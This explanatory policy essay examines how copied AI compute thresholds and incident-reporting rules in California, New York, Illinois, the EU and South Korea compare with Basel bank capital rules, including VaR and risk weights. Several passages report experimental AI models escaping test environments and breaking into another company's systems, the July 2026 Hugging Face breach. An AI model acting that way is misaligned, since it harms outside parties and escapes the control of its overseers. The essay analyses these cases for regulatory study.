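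The narrower definition also works against the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law was meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators could write better rules later. For that purpose, near misses are at least as useful as disasters, and there are many more of them. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions for the same reason. A law that requires reports only after an injury or a billion-dollar loss will produce very little evidence early enough to serve as a warning. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

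### California's November report

California published its own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites as background dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

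Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said the report blames the law's reliance on a compute threshold. The governor's announcement doesn't describe the report that way, but two of the recommendations it lists are relevant. Mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies would make any compute threshold less important, and broader incident reporting would address the gap that OpenAI's models exposed.

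If McCandlish's description is right, the report's diagnosis applies only partly to the July breach. Even if California had lowered its threshold to 10^24 operations in 2025, OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to report the breach, because nobody was injured. The threshold matters more for a different group of models, and McCandlish provides the best evidence about them.

### Frontier models below 10^26

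In December 2026, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some at the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, SB 53 does not treat them as frontier models.

Anthropic's statement is much more direct evidence than the research on algorithmic efficiency, which came mainly from small or old models. Anthropic knows how much compute it used, while outsiders have to estimate a closed model's compute from clues such as chip purchases. The statement also agrees with Epoch AI's count from May 2026, in which most of the largest models were between the EU's and California's thresholds.

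McCandlish did not give a total for each model or explain how Anthropic counted. If Anthropic counted only pre-training, some of these models could still be above the threshold under California's rule, which includes later stages. "Less than 10^26" could also mean 9×10^25, which California could cover by lowering its threshold slightly, or 10^25, which even the EU's threshold might miss.

We also can't tell from "most" which models were above the line. If Anthropic has trained at least one of them with more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue makes it a large one. It must then publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, however much compute its other models used. But SB 53 would not require a transparency report for each smaller model at release, or an incident report if one of them broke into another company's systems.

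On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. Sacks argued that the threshold was about 100 times too low because leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Under the proposed threshold, smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced models.

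Both claims can be true, even though they are at least ten times apart. A company could train its largest model with 10^27 operations, then use that model's outputs to train three smaller ones with 5×10^25 each. The largest model would match Sacks's figure, and the smaller ones, which are perhaps the ones most customers use, would match McCandlish's. SB 53 would treat only the largest as a frontier model, and California's definition does not list the parent model's compute among what counts toward the smaller models' totals.

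Companies may also differ in how efficiently they use compute. If one company needs 10^27 operations to reach a capability and another needs 9×10^25, the second is about 11 times as efficient. At the yearly rates in the previous section, efficiency would improve by that factor in about a year if g = 10 and in a little over two years if g = 3. A threshold can therefore be out of date for one company while it still works for another.

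Both speakers also had reasons to choose the figures they did. A high figure for leading models supports Sacks's case against the proposal because it makes a 10^25 threshold look excessive. Anthropic wants stronger federal rules, and a low figure for Claude helps its case by making 10^26 look inadequate. Anthropic could also afford to comply with a lower threshold more easily than a start-up could, and the claim reflects well on its engineers. But McCandlish was pointing out that a law leaves out many of the company's own products, which a company trying to avoid regulation would have little reason to volunteer. Anthropic had also given a similar warning when it endorsed SB 53.

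The disclosure comes close to meeting the second condition for a correlated blind spot, that dangerous models are among those the rules get wrong. It falls short because "at the frontier" presumably refers to general capability, and a model can be near the frontier without being able to cause a catastrophe. But the July breach showed what OpenAI's experimental models could do without being asked, and a Claude model of similar ability trained with 8×10^25 operations would be outside the definition. If one of the models in Anthropic's own incidents was below the threshold, SB 53 excluded that incident because of both the model's training compute and the size of the harm.

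### Would the other laws have covered the breach?

Of the laws compared earlier, only the EU's, California's and South Korea's were in force in July 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. States with the same text could not have missed the breach together, because only California's version was in force.

New York and Illinois would probably have missed it too if their laws had been in force. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York and Illinois both based their definition of catastrophic risk closely on California's, so an incident that injures no one and causes far less than $1 billion in damage would probably not have to be reported in any of the three states. New York's and Illinois's shorter reporting deadlines would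 not change this, because they apply only to incidents that must be reported.

New York's original act had a broader definition, closely following SB 1047's, that included models acting without a user's request and critical failures of control. The legislature replaced it with California's wording in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's models behaved in a way that fit the old definition fairly well. This was the year's clearest example of a drawback of copying, and it was unrelated to the number of operations.

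Illinois had less chance to learn from the breach because Governor Pritzker signed its law on 6 July, about two weeks before the breach became public.

New York could still diverge from California without a new statute, because its regulator can write rules. The regulator might read the clause on deception to cover a model that breaks out of a test environment.

The EU's case is almost the reverse of California's. GPT-4 probably passed the EU's lower threshold in 2023, so two of OpenAI's advanced research models in 2026 were almost certainly above it. The EU also defines a serious incident more broadly. The AI Act includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, asks for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

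Applying the EU's AI Act is difficult here because OpenAI had not released the models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. But in its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its main pre-training run and expects developers to manage systemic risk throughout it. It is unsettled whether the exemption or the guidelines would prevail if an experimental model attacked a company during testing.

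Another reason South Korea's law may fail is that its requirement of widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights is hard to apply to an experimental model with no outside users, however much compute its training used.

There is no public sign that OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office or the South Korean ministry, but this is weak evidence either way because regulators usually keep such reports confidential. California's SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

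| Law | In force in July 2026? | Models above the compute line? | Would the law have required a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably, but not publicly known | No, because the harm was too small |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Same as California | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Same as California | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Almost certainly | Unclear, because the models were unreleased |
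| South Korea AI Basic Act | Yes, with fines suspended | Same as California | Probably not, because the models had no public users |

The three American laws all missed the breach for the same reason. The EU and South Korea may also have missed it, but because of different clauses, so a small change in the facts would have produced different results across the laws. If OpenAI had already released the models to customers in Europe, the EU's exemption for testing would not have applied, but the three state laws would still have required no report. If the attack had injured someone, the state laws would probably have applied, while the dispute over how EU law treats unreleased models would have continued.

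### Responses that did not depend on compute

The strongest legal response relied on laws much older than any compute threshold. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

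The suit claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably endangers or disturbs the community, such as polluting a river. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive statements about safety. Neither legal claim requires California to prove how much compute OpenAI used, whether it had released the models or whether anyone was injured on the scale set by SB 53.

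The court has not yet ruled on these claims, and the state must still show that OpenAI's testing was unfair, deceptive or a nuisance. OpenAI had responded to the breach in August by promising more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Lecher reports that this did not satisfy the state.

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to News Made Clear. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove 400 violations under the older law to match the maximum for one SB 53 violation. It is unclear how a court would count violations when 700 agents took part in one breach. The state also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, which may matter more to the company than the fine.

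California also had a binding agreement that applied only to OpenAI. Bonta's office approved the company's 2025 restructuring under that agreement, which included security commitments and an internal safety committee, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. The agreement doesn't need a threshold because it names the company, but the state could obtain it only because OpenAI needed approval to restructure.

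Other authorities also used general powers. A coalition of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Most states have no frontier AI law, but all have consumer protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also used its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices to demand testimony from Anthropic executives.

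Regulators using these powers make different errors than they would with a compute threshold. A small developer with a model trained on 10^24 operations can deceive or endanger the public as easily as OpenAI can, and the FTC can ask for documents without knowing the model's compute. Consumer protection law is a rule based on another metric, and meeting that metric is enough to bring a company under the law.

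But enforcement under general laws comes late. California sued four months after the breach, whereas SB 53 would have required a report within 15 days if it had applied. Authorities also can't enforce general laws until they learn of an incident. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, and Hugging Face was a large company with its own security staff and good reason to investigate. An attorney general might never learn of an incident confined to a developer's own computers. According to Lecher, Bonta said that OpenAI had not provided detailed information on dozens of other incidents. Under a duty to report, the state would have received that information without a subpoena.

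Both approaches therefore have the same weakness. SB 53 relies on developers to report incidents, and the investigations followed from one that a developer had announced. If a company kept quiet about an escape with no outside victim, regulators could miss it under both the frontier AI law and the consumer protection law.

One response did come from a private capability test. Less than a month after the breach, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical level in the company's own safety rules, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. No regulator's compute threshold played a part in that decision. However, OpenAI was free to set the test, run it and decide on the consequences, and its safeguards had failed a few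 weeks before.

### A single failure and a likely shared one

The July breach was a failure in one jurisdiction, because California's text was not in force anywhere else. The known facts suggest that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach because of how California defines an incident. The breach therefore does not prove that copied compute thresholds have already made several regulators miss the same model.

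It does show how such a failure would occur. If another company's models carry out a similar attack in January 2027 and no legislature has acted by then, probably none of the three states, California, New York and Illinois, will have a right to a report. Their incident definitions will all miss the attack for the same reason, just as identical compute thresholds would all miss the same model. New York's original wording was broader, so copying would have directly caused at least part of that shared failure.

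McCandlish's disclosure points to a second shared gap, in the compute threshold itself. A Claude model below 10^26 falls outside the definition in all three states, as long as they count compute the same way. It would probably still exceed the EU's threshold, so the gap is probably not worldwide. No public incident in 2026 is known to have gone unreported because of the compute threshold alone, so this blind spot is likely but not yet demonstrated.

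The two gaps would need separate fixes. If California broadens its incident definition in response to the November report but keeps the 10^26 threshold, it will learn about the next breach by a very large model but may not learn about one by a smaller Claude. If New York and Illinois do not follow, they will still have the definition they copied from California after California has abandoned it.

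## What happened when bank regulators shared one way of measuring risk?

Copied AI thresholds are too recent to have a record of shared failures, but bank regulation has one. In 1988, regulators in the richest economies agreed on a common rule for how much capital banks must hold against losses. In 2007 and 2008, several of the largest banks they supervised lost enormous sums on the same kind of security, which the rules had treated as very safe. Some economists had warned years earlier that shared measures of risk could lead banks to make the same mistakes at the same time.

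### Capital, risk weights and the 8 percent ratio

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it doesn't have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and past profits. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders bear the loss, capital falls to 3, and the bank can still repay every depositor. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the loss is larger than the bank's capital, so it can't repay all its depositors in full.

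The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) countries set up the Basel Committee in 1975, after several bank failures, so that supervisors could work together. Its agreements have no legal force until each country writes them into its own rules. The 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is a percentage that stands for how risky an asset is, and the calculation is short:

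Required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount held

The Basel Committee's text also defined capital and listed the risk weights. All the G10 countries had adopted the accord by 1993, so they shared the number, the metric and much of the counting method, although national supervisors kept some discretion.

The weights were a crude proxy for risk. A loan to any ordinary company had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank needed 8 in capital for every 100 it lent, whether the borrower was very safe or close to failure. Since the weaker company would pay more interest, banks had some reason to prefer it. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a policy brief about German bank lending, compares this uniform weight to a flat tax.

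Later versions were meant to measure risk more finely. An amendment in January 1996 first let banks use their own models to set part of their capital, according to the Basel Committee's own history. These Value-at-Risk models estimate how much a bank could lose on the securities, currencies and other assets it trades. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) defined market risk as the risk of losses from movements in market prices.

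Basel II, which the Committee finished in 2004, extended this method to ordinary lending. Under its standardized approach, the risk weight of a loan or bond depended on the borrower's grade from a credit rating agency such as Moody's. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimated for itself how likely each borrower was to default and, in the most advanced version, how much of the loan it would then lose. Regulators in different countries used the same formula to turn each bank's estimates into a capital requirement.

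### Why every bank found the same assets cheap

In a securitization, a bank or other company bundles many loans, such as mortgages, and sells claims on the repayments, divided into tranches. The "equity" tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after all those below it are wiped out. Rating agencies gave most top tranches AAA, their highest grade.

*Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) describes how the United States changed its weights for these securities in November 2001. Until then, the weight depended on the type of asset. Mortgage securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company, had a weight of 20 percent, while similar securities without such a guarantee had 50 percent or more. Afterwards, the weight depended on the credit rating, with 20 percent for AAA and AA tranches,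 50 percent for A, 100 percent for BBB and 150 percent for BB. A bank that kept an equity tranche needed a dollar of capital for every dollar it held.

The effect on a bank's choices is easy to calculate.

| Asset worth 100 | Risk weight | Capital required | Amount that 8 of capital can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA securitization tranche | 20% | 1.6 | 500 |
| Mortgage | 50% | 4 | 200 |
| Corporate loan | 100% | 8 | 100 |

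Suppose a bank earns 0.5 a year, after funding costs, on 100 of AAA tranches and 1.5 on a corporate loan of 100. The loan earns three times as much but requires five times as much capital. The bank's return on capital is therefore 31 percent on the tranches (0.5 / 1.6) and 19 percent on the loan (1.5 / 8). Every bank that made this calculation under the same rules would get the same answer.

Banks could also reduce the capital they needed for nearly the same loans by turning mortgages into securities. A pool of mortgages worth 100 needs 4 of capital. If the bank securitizes the pool, keeps an AAA tranche of 80 and sells the rest, it needs only 1.28. The buyers take the first losses, but the bank would still lose money in a housing collapse bad enough to reach the top tranche. An AAA tranche of that size is realistic, since Erel's team cite research in which more than 80 percent of the value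 of subprime mortgage deals was rated AAA. The saving depended on selling the riskiest part, because a bank that kept an equity tranche of 4 would need 4 of capital for that tranche alone.

If the rating was too generous, every bank that relied on it and on the same low weight would be short of capital. A bank that held only the minimum of 1.6 against 100 of AAA tranches would lose all of that capital if the tranches fell in value by 2 percent.

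### Most banks hardly used the advantage

If low capital requirements alone explained the purchases, nearly every American bank should have bought these tranches. Erel and colleagues tested this by estimating how much 231 publicly traded bank holding companies, each with at least $1 billion in assets, owned at the end of 2006. Banks did not report the tranches separately, but they had to report how much they held at each risk weight. The researchers took the securities weighted at 20 and 50 percent, subtracted those backed by the government or its agencies, and added mortgage securities held for trading.

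The median bank had less than 0.2 percent of its assets in highly rated tranches, and the mean was about 1.3 percent. Banks with large trading businesses averaged about 5 percent, or 6.6 percent including the off-balance-sheet investment vehicles they sponsored. Citigroup had 10.7 percent including those vehicles, or roughly $201 billion. Without the vehicles, all 231 banks together held $228 billion, up from $64 billion in 2002.

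The best predictor of a bank's holdings was how much securitization it did itself. Banks that did a lot of it had unsold tranches on hand, knew the product, and could reassure investors by keeping some tranches themselves. Among large banks, holdings did not rise with size, which counts against the idea that banks bought tranches because they expected a government rescue. The researchers also found no link between holdings and executives' pay incentives or the standing of a bank's risk managers.

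The study found that the simplest version of the capital-saving explanation, in which all banks respond alike, doesn't fit the data, but a subtler version does. The banks with the most to gain from saving capital may also have been the ones that went into securitization, and the study can't separate those two motives.

These findings show that banks can respond differently to the same incentive. But counting the banks that held many highly rated tranches understates the danger, because a few giant banks can damage a whole financial system. The typical bank's lack of interest in the tranches therefore did little to contain the damage. Banks in the top fifth by holdings of these tranches had returns about 14 percent lower during the crisis, although they had not looked riskier beforehand by the usual measures. In the last quarter of 2007 alone, Citibank wrote down $18 billion, $17 billion of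 it directly or indirectly because of the tranches.

The estimates also leave out investment banks, which did not have to report comparable figures, and include tranches backed by credit card and car loans, many of which held up fairly well.

### Value at Risk and forced selling

Risk weights can lead banks to buy the same assets in good times. Value at Risk (VaR) can make them sell the same assets in a crisis. A bank's VaR is an estimate of the loss that it should exceed only rarely. At the 99 percent level that regulators chose, the bank should lose more than its one-day VaR on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. If price changes follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the formula is:

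VaR = 2.33 × σ × V

Here V is the value of the position and σ (sigma) is its daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily percentage price changes. Suppose ten banks each hold 1,000 worth of the same asset, which has a daily volatility of 1 percent, and each bank has a VaR limit of 23.3.

1. Each bank's VaR is 2.33 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 23.3, exactly at the limit.
2. Bad news doubles volatility to 2 percent, so each bank's VaR doubles to 46.6.
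3. To get back within the limit, each bank has to halve its position to 500. Together they sell 5,000.
4. So much selling drives the price down and raises volatility again, to 2.5 percent for example. The largest position within the limit is now 400, so each bank sells another 100.

Each sale reduces the seller's risk and increases everyone else's. The process stops when enough buyers appear who are not bound by the same limit, or whose models still show low risk.

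The rules left banks some room to avoid these sales. A bank with spare capital could keep its position, and the 1996 amendment based the capital requirement partly on a 60-day average of VaR, which slowed the increase. But the limits banks set for their own traders could take effect the same day, and the amendment gave banks a reason to build their risk management around VaR.

In December 2000, about a month before the Basel Committee published its main proposals for Basel II, Avinash Persaud, then head of global trading and research at State Street Bank, argued that investors tend to follow one another and that risk rules tied to market prices can make this more destructive (Persaud, 2000, *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*). As Institutional Investor's *Mass in Motion* explained his argument, many banks followed the same risk guidelines, so a small rise in an asset's volatility could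 set off alarms at several of them and start them all selling. Persaud wrote that tighter rules of this kind "can turn events from bad to worse".

### The academics' response to Basel II

Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) gave a fuller warning in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, their May reply to the Basel Committee's request for comments on its proposals. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a VaR model's forecast of market volatility changes the market if banks trade on it. This matters little in calm periods, because banks have different aims and positions, and their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, banks with similar models make similar trades, and the effects add up.

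They supported this with a simulated market in which some investors were more willing than others to take risks. Without VaR rules, the bolder investors bought when the cautious ones had to sell. Under the rules, the bolder investors reached their own limits and could not buy. Prices then fell further and took longer to recover, and in some cases the rules caused a market to collapse that would otherwise have survived.

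They also gave two historical examples of many institutions trying to sell at once. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days. Banks, hedge funds and companies had all been borrowing yen to buy dollar assets, and they tried to close those trades at the same time. In the 1987 stock market crash, many institutions used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling futures contracts as prices fell. It had worked well when only some of them needed to sell at once, but it failed when they all did.

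Both cases show how dangerous similar strategies can be, but not that shared regulation made them similar. The 1987 crash came before Basel I, and in 1998 many of the dollar sellers were hedge funds and companies outside the Basel rules. The only evidence that VaR rules themselves make matters worse comes from the simulation, whose results depend on its assumptions about how investors behave.

Some of their other criticisms concern errors that banks would share even if none of them sold anything. Under the proposals, banks had to use at least one year of past data, and in practice they used no more than that. If the past year was calm, every bank's data omitted the same earlier crash. Daníelsson had found that forecasts were more precise with a longer history, such as ten years.

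VaR also doesn't measure how large the rare losses are. If a bank's VaR is $1 million, the worst possible loss could be $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank could use options to move its risk beyond the 99 percent point, where VaR wouldn't capture it. Every regulator that relied on VaR would miss that risk, however strict its capital requirement was.

Daníelsson and colleagues distrusted credit ratings too. Agencies often disagreed about the same company, their methods were hard to check, and many companies had no rating at all. In the United States, 94 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 index had one, compared with 53 percent of the 30 companies in Germany's DAX. Under the proposals, a loan to an unrated company would also get a lower risk weight than a loan to one rated below BB-, so a risky company could help its lenders by avoiding a rating. Daníelsson and colleagues worried that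 agencies would contradict one another, but with mortgage tranches the agencies made the same mistake and rated them too high.

Basel II gave national supervisors discretion to raise or relax a bank's requirements. Daníelsson and colleagues welcomed this because a supervisor could respond flexibly in a crisis, but they feared that some would be lenient with their own banks to help them compete. Although they opposed a common model of risk that made banks behave alike, they supported common enforcement and asked for a mechanism to make sure that supervisors used their discretion in the same way everywhere.

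*An Academic Response to Basel II* makes a similar distinction between giving information to regulators and making it public. If banks tell a regulator what they hold, the regulator can spot a dangerous concentration. If the regulator then publishes the totals, banks may avoid a panic caused by ignorance, but they will also act on the same information at the same time. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that more public disclosure always makes markets safer.

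### When safer banks make a riskier system

Banks can end up with the same weaknesses even if each one manages its risks sensibly. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this mathematically in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail. But if other banks spread their money over the same assets, the banks become more likely to fail together, and the damage to the economy tends to rise faster than the number of failures.

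An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two assets have independent losses. Each year, each asset has an 8 percent chance of losing 40 percent of its value and a 2 percent chance of losing 80 percent. A bank fails if it loses more than 30 percent of its total assets.

If a bank puts everything into one asset, either kind of loss ruins it, so it fails with a probability of 10 percent. If it splits its money equally between the two, it survives a 40 percent fall in one of them, which costs it only 20 percent. It fails if either asset loses 80 percent or if both lose 40 percent:

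(1 − 0.98²) + 0.08² = 0.0396 + 0.0064 = 0.046

Splitting the money cuts the bank's chance of failure by more than half. The result for two banks depends on whether they hold the same assets.

| What the two banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One asset each, not the same one | 10% | 1% |
| The same two assets, split equally | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Two assets each, with none in common | 4.6% | 0.2% |

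When both banks hold the same two assets, neither fails without the other, so the correlation between their failures is 1. Each bank is safer than it would be with one asset, but it is 4.6 times as likely that both will fail.

Two identical banks are worse for society than two specialized banks only if a double failure costs more than five times as much as a single failure. If a single failure costs 1 and a double failure costs k, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01k for the specialized banks and 0.046k for the identical ones. A regulator that cares about the number of failures would prefer the banks to diversify in the same way, but one that fears a general collapse might not.

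The last row of the table, which requires four assets, avoids the choice. Beale and colleagues call for something similar, a "more diverse diversification" in which regulators reward banks for spreading their risks in different ways from one another. They suggest this could make the system more stable and might reduce the need for extra capital.

*Systemic risk from investment similarities* adds forced selling to the calculation. In one example, two funds each hold three assets in equal amounts, and a shock makes one fund sell everything. The system loses about 67 percent of its value if the funds share one asset and 75 percent if they share two, although each fund is equally diversified in both cases. In another version, the second fund spreads its money over more assets, including another one that the first fund holds. The loss is then 72 percent, still higher than when the funds shared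 only one asset.

In all these models, similar holdings are enough to cause trouble, whatever makes them similar. Banks would have a reason to diversify in the same way even without a regulator. A common rule can strengthen that tendency, as the low weight on AAA tranches did for some banks, but the models don't measure how much of the similarity comes from regulation. Neither the examples nor the mathematics can show how close real banks were to the dangerous case.

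### When banks measure their own risk

Evidence from Germany suggests that Basel II's internal models gave banks a common reason to err in one direction, even though each bank built its own, which might be expected to make their errors more varied. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual loans from before and after Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. A bank could use its own risk estimates or stay with the traditional approach, under which its estimates didn't affect how much capital it had to hold.

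Supervisors approved the models gradually, so at any one time some loans were under the new rules and others were not, and the two groups could be compared. If banks' estimates were simply poor, they should have been about equally poor for both groups. If banks understated risk to save capital, the errors should have appeared mainly where an estimate affected the capital requirement.

The results fit the second explanation. Banks reported lower risk for loans under the new approach, but actual defaults and losses were higher, according to the policy brief on the same research. The working-paper version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2016), put the gap between reported and actual default risk at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. A loan that a bank reported as having a 1 percent chance of default would have had a 1.5 to 2 percent chance. Banks that had more to gain from underreporting risk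 underreported it more.

The same banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew about the extra risk. An honest mistake in a model should have lowered both the reported risk and the interest rate, so the banks probably had another reason for reporting less risk.

Large banks gained at the expense of small ones, partly because sophisticated models are expensive to build and get approved. Behn and colleagues concluded that complicated rules can backfire when regulators can't easily detect strategic reporting. The study covers only one country and one type of lending, but its comparison of loans is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of lending before and after the crisis.

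In Knight and Leveson's software experiment, programmers working separately made the same errors because parts of the task were hard. The German banks also worked separately, and they knew their borrowers, but they made the same error because the rule rewarded them all for underestimating risk. More models would not have corrected it, because each new model's owner would have had the same incentive.

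### Common rules gave very different results

In 2013 the Basel Committee published three exercises that tested whether different banks' models produced similar results for the same question. The models' results differed, which suggests that common rules had not turned the banks into copies of one another.

For its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013), the Basel Committee asked 15 international banks to calculate the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios. The answers differed substantially. About a quarter of the variation arose because national supervisors applied the common rule differently, setting different multipliers by which banks had to scale up their models' results. Much of the rest came from the banks' modelling choices.

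In December a second exercise repeated the test with 17 banks from nine countries and more complicated portfolios. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reported the capital each bank would need for two large, diversified portfolios:

| Portfolio | Lowest requirement | Highest requirement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler positions only | €8.6 million | €18.5 million | 2.1 |
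| All positions, including complex ones | €6.3 million | €19.7 million | 3.1 |

By then the supervisors' multipliers had moved closer together, and setting them all to the minimum of 3 barely changed the spread. One of the main causes was that banks used different lengths of historical data. When the Committee recalculated VaR using the same length of data and the same values for two other settings, the variation fell by about a third.

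For ordinary lending, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 large banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers. The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the overall level of risk. These differences could move an outlying bank's capital ratio 2 percentage points above or below a 10 percent benchmark, though most banks were closer. The study also examined the actual loans of more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in the banks' assets, as the rules intended.

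Banks shared a metric and most of a formula but did not count in the same way, so two banks with the same official capital ratio might be carrying very different risks. This is a serious objection to the claim that Basel made all banks assess risk identically.

Differences between banks' estimates are a weaker objection to the forced-selling argument, because that argument depends on whether the estimates change together. Suppose one bank's model gives a VaR of 6 for a portfolio and another's gives 19. If volatility doubles and both models reflect it, the figures become 12 and 38. If each bank was already at its limit, both would have to halve their positions, despite their different estimates. The December exercise ran for two weeks in June 2013, which is too short to show how the models' estimates would change in a crisis.

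The agreement on rankings could similarly lead banks to make more of the same kinds of loans. Banks that disagree about how much capital a group of loans needs may still agree on which loans are cheapest to hold.

The tests also used imaginary portfolios much smaller than real ones, included few banks, and took place about five years after the crisis, under revised rules. They can't show how varied the models were in 2007. But Daníelsson had already found in 2000 that common methods of estimating VaR could produce estimates that differed by a factor of five, so the variation was probably not new.

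The December report acknowledged that some diversity was desirable, because banks that all modelled risk the same way could make the system less stable. It still recommended giving banks fewer modelling choices, since too much variation made capital ratios hard to trust and competition unfair. When regulators later finished Basel III, they restricted internal models further and limited how far the models could reduce the capital a bank was required to hold (Bundesbank, 2018).

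### Did harmonization cause the financial crisis?

*The systemic risk of international financial regulation (Part 2)*, an article from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market British think tank, calls harmonized regulation "a recipe for herding and making mistakes on a big scale". It argues that when banks everywhere manage risk in similar ways, a random shock will hit more countries and more institutions at once.

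The timing counts against blaming Basel II, which was still being introduced when the crisis began. Wood reported in *Basel II backlash*, during the crisis, that officials were already calling for a review of rules that were not yet fully in force. US regulators introduced their low risk weight on AAA tranches in 2001, three years before the Basel Committee finished Basel II. Critics can still blame Basel I's 8 percent ratio and the 1996 amendment, which were in force, but the best-known warnings were about Basel II.

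International comparisons don't settle the question either. Canada applied the same accord, and none of its banks failed in the crisis, so the shared rules did not lead to bank failures everywhere. But Canadian banks also differed in their mortgage lending, their funding and the other national rules they followed. A good test would compare countries inside the accord with similar countries outside it, but all of the G10 countries had joined by 1993, which left few large banking systems for comparison.

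A shared risk weight does harm only when it is wrong, and then it does the same harm wherever regulators use it. If American regulators had given AAA tranches a weight of 100 percent, their banks would have needed $8 of capital instead of $1.60 for every $100 of tranches they held. That would have protected them better even if every other country had used the same weight. Forced selling is different, because banks that measure their risks correctly can still damage one another by reacting in the same way.

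The claims about incentives have the best evidence. The capital rules let every bank they covered hold less capital against some assets, and the German loan records are good evidence that banks understated risk when doing so lowered their capital requirements. The American data show that a few banks built up very large holdings under those rules, but not that the lower requirements were their main reason. The claim that harmonization caused the crisis rests on models, analogies with earlier crashes, and a sequence of events that also fits other explanations, including inflated credit ratings and the securitization business of a few large banks. No study here compares the actual crisis with what would have happened if each country had measured bank risk in its own way.

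## How far does the banking evidence apply to AI thresholds?

Even if common capital rules made the financial crisis worse, copied compute thresholds would be dangerous for the same reasons only if they worked similarly. The argument from banking depends on three claims: a shared rule changes what firms do, one firm's failure spreads to others, and a shared rule makes supervisors look in the same places.

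### A threshold changes less than a risk weight

The German loan records are good evidence that banks respond to a rule they share. But a compute threshold affects a developer only when a planned model comes close to it, whereas a risk weight affects almost everything a bank does, because every loan it makes changes the capital it needs.

Suppose crossing 10^26 operations adds $5 million in compliance costs for a model, and 10^26 operations cost $70 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. A developer planning a run of 1.02×10^26 operations can avoid the duties by training about 2 percent less, which also saves $1.4 million on chips. A developer planning 3×10^26 would have to give up two-thirds of its training compute to save the same $5 million, and one planning 10^24 wouldn't face the duties anyway. The threshold should therefore produce a cluster of models just below 10^26 and change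 little elsewhere.

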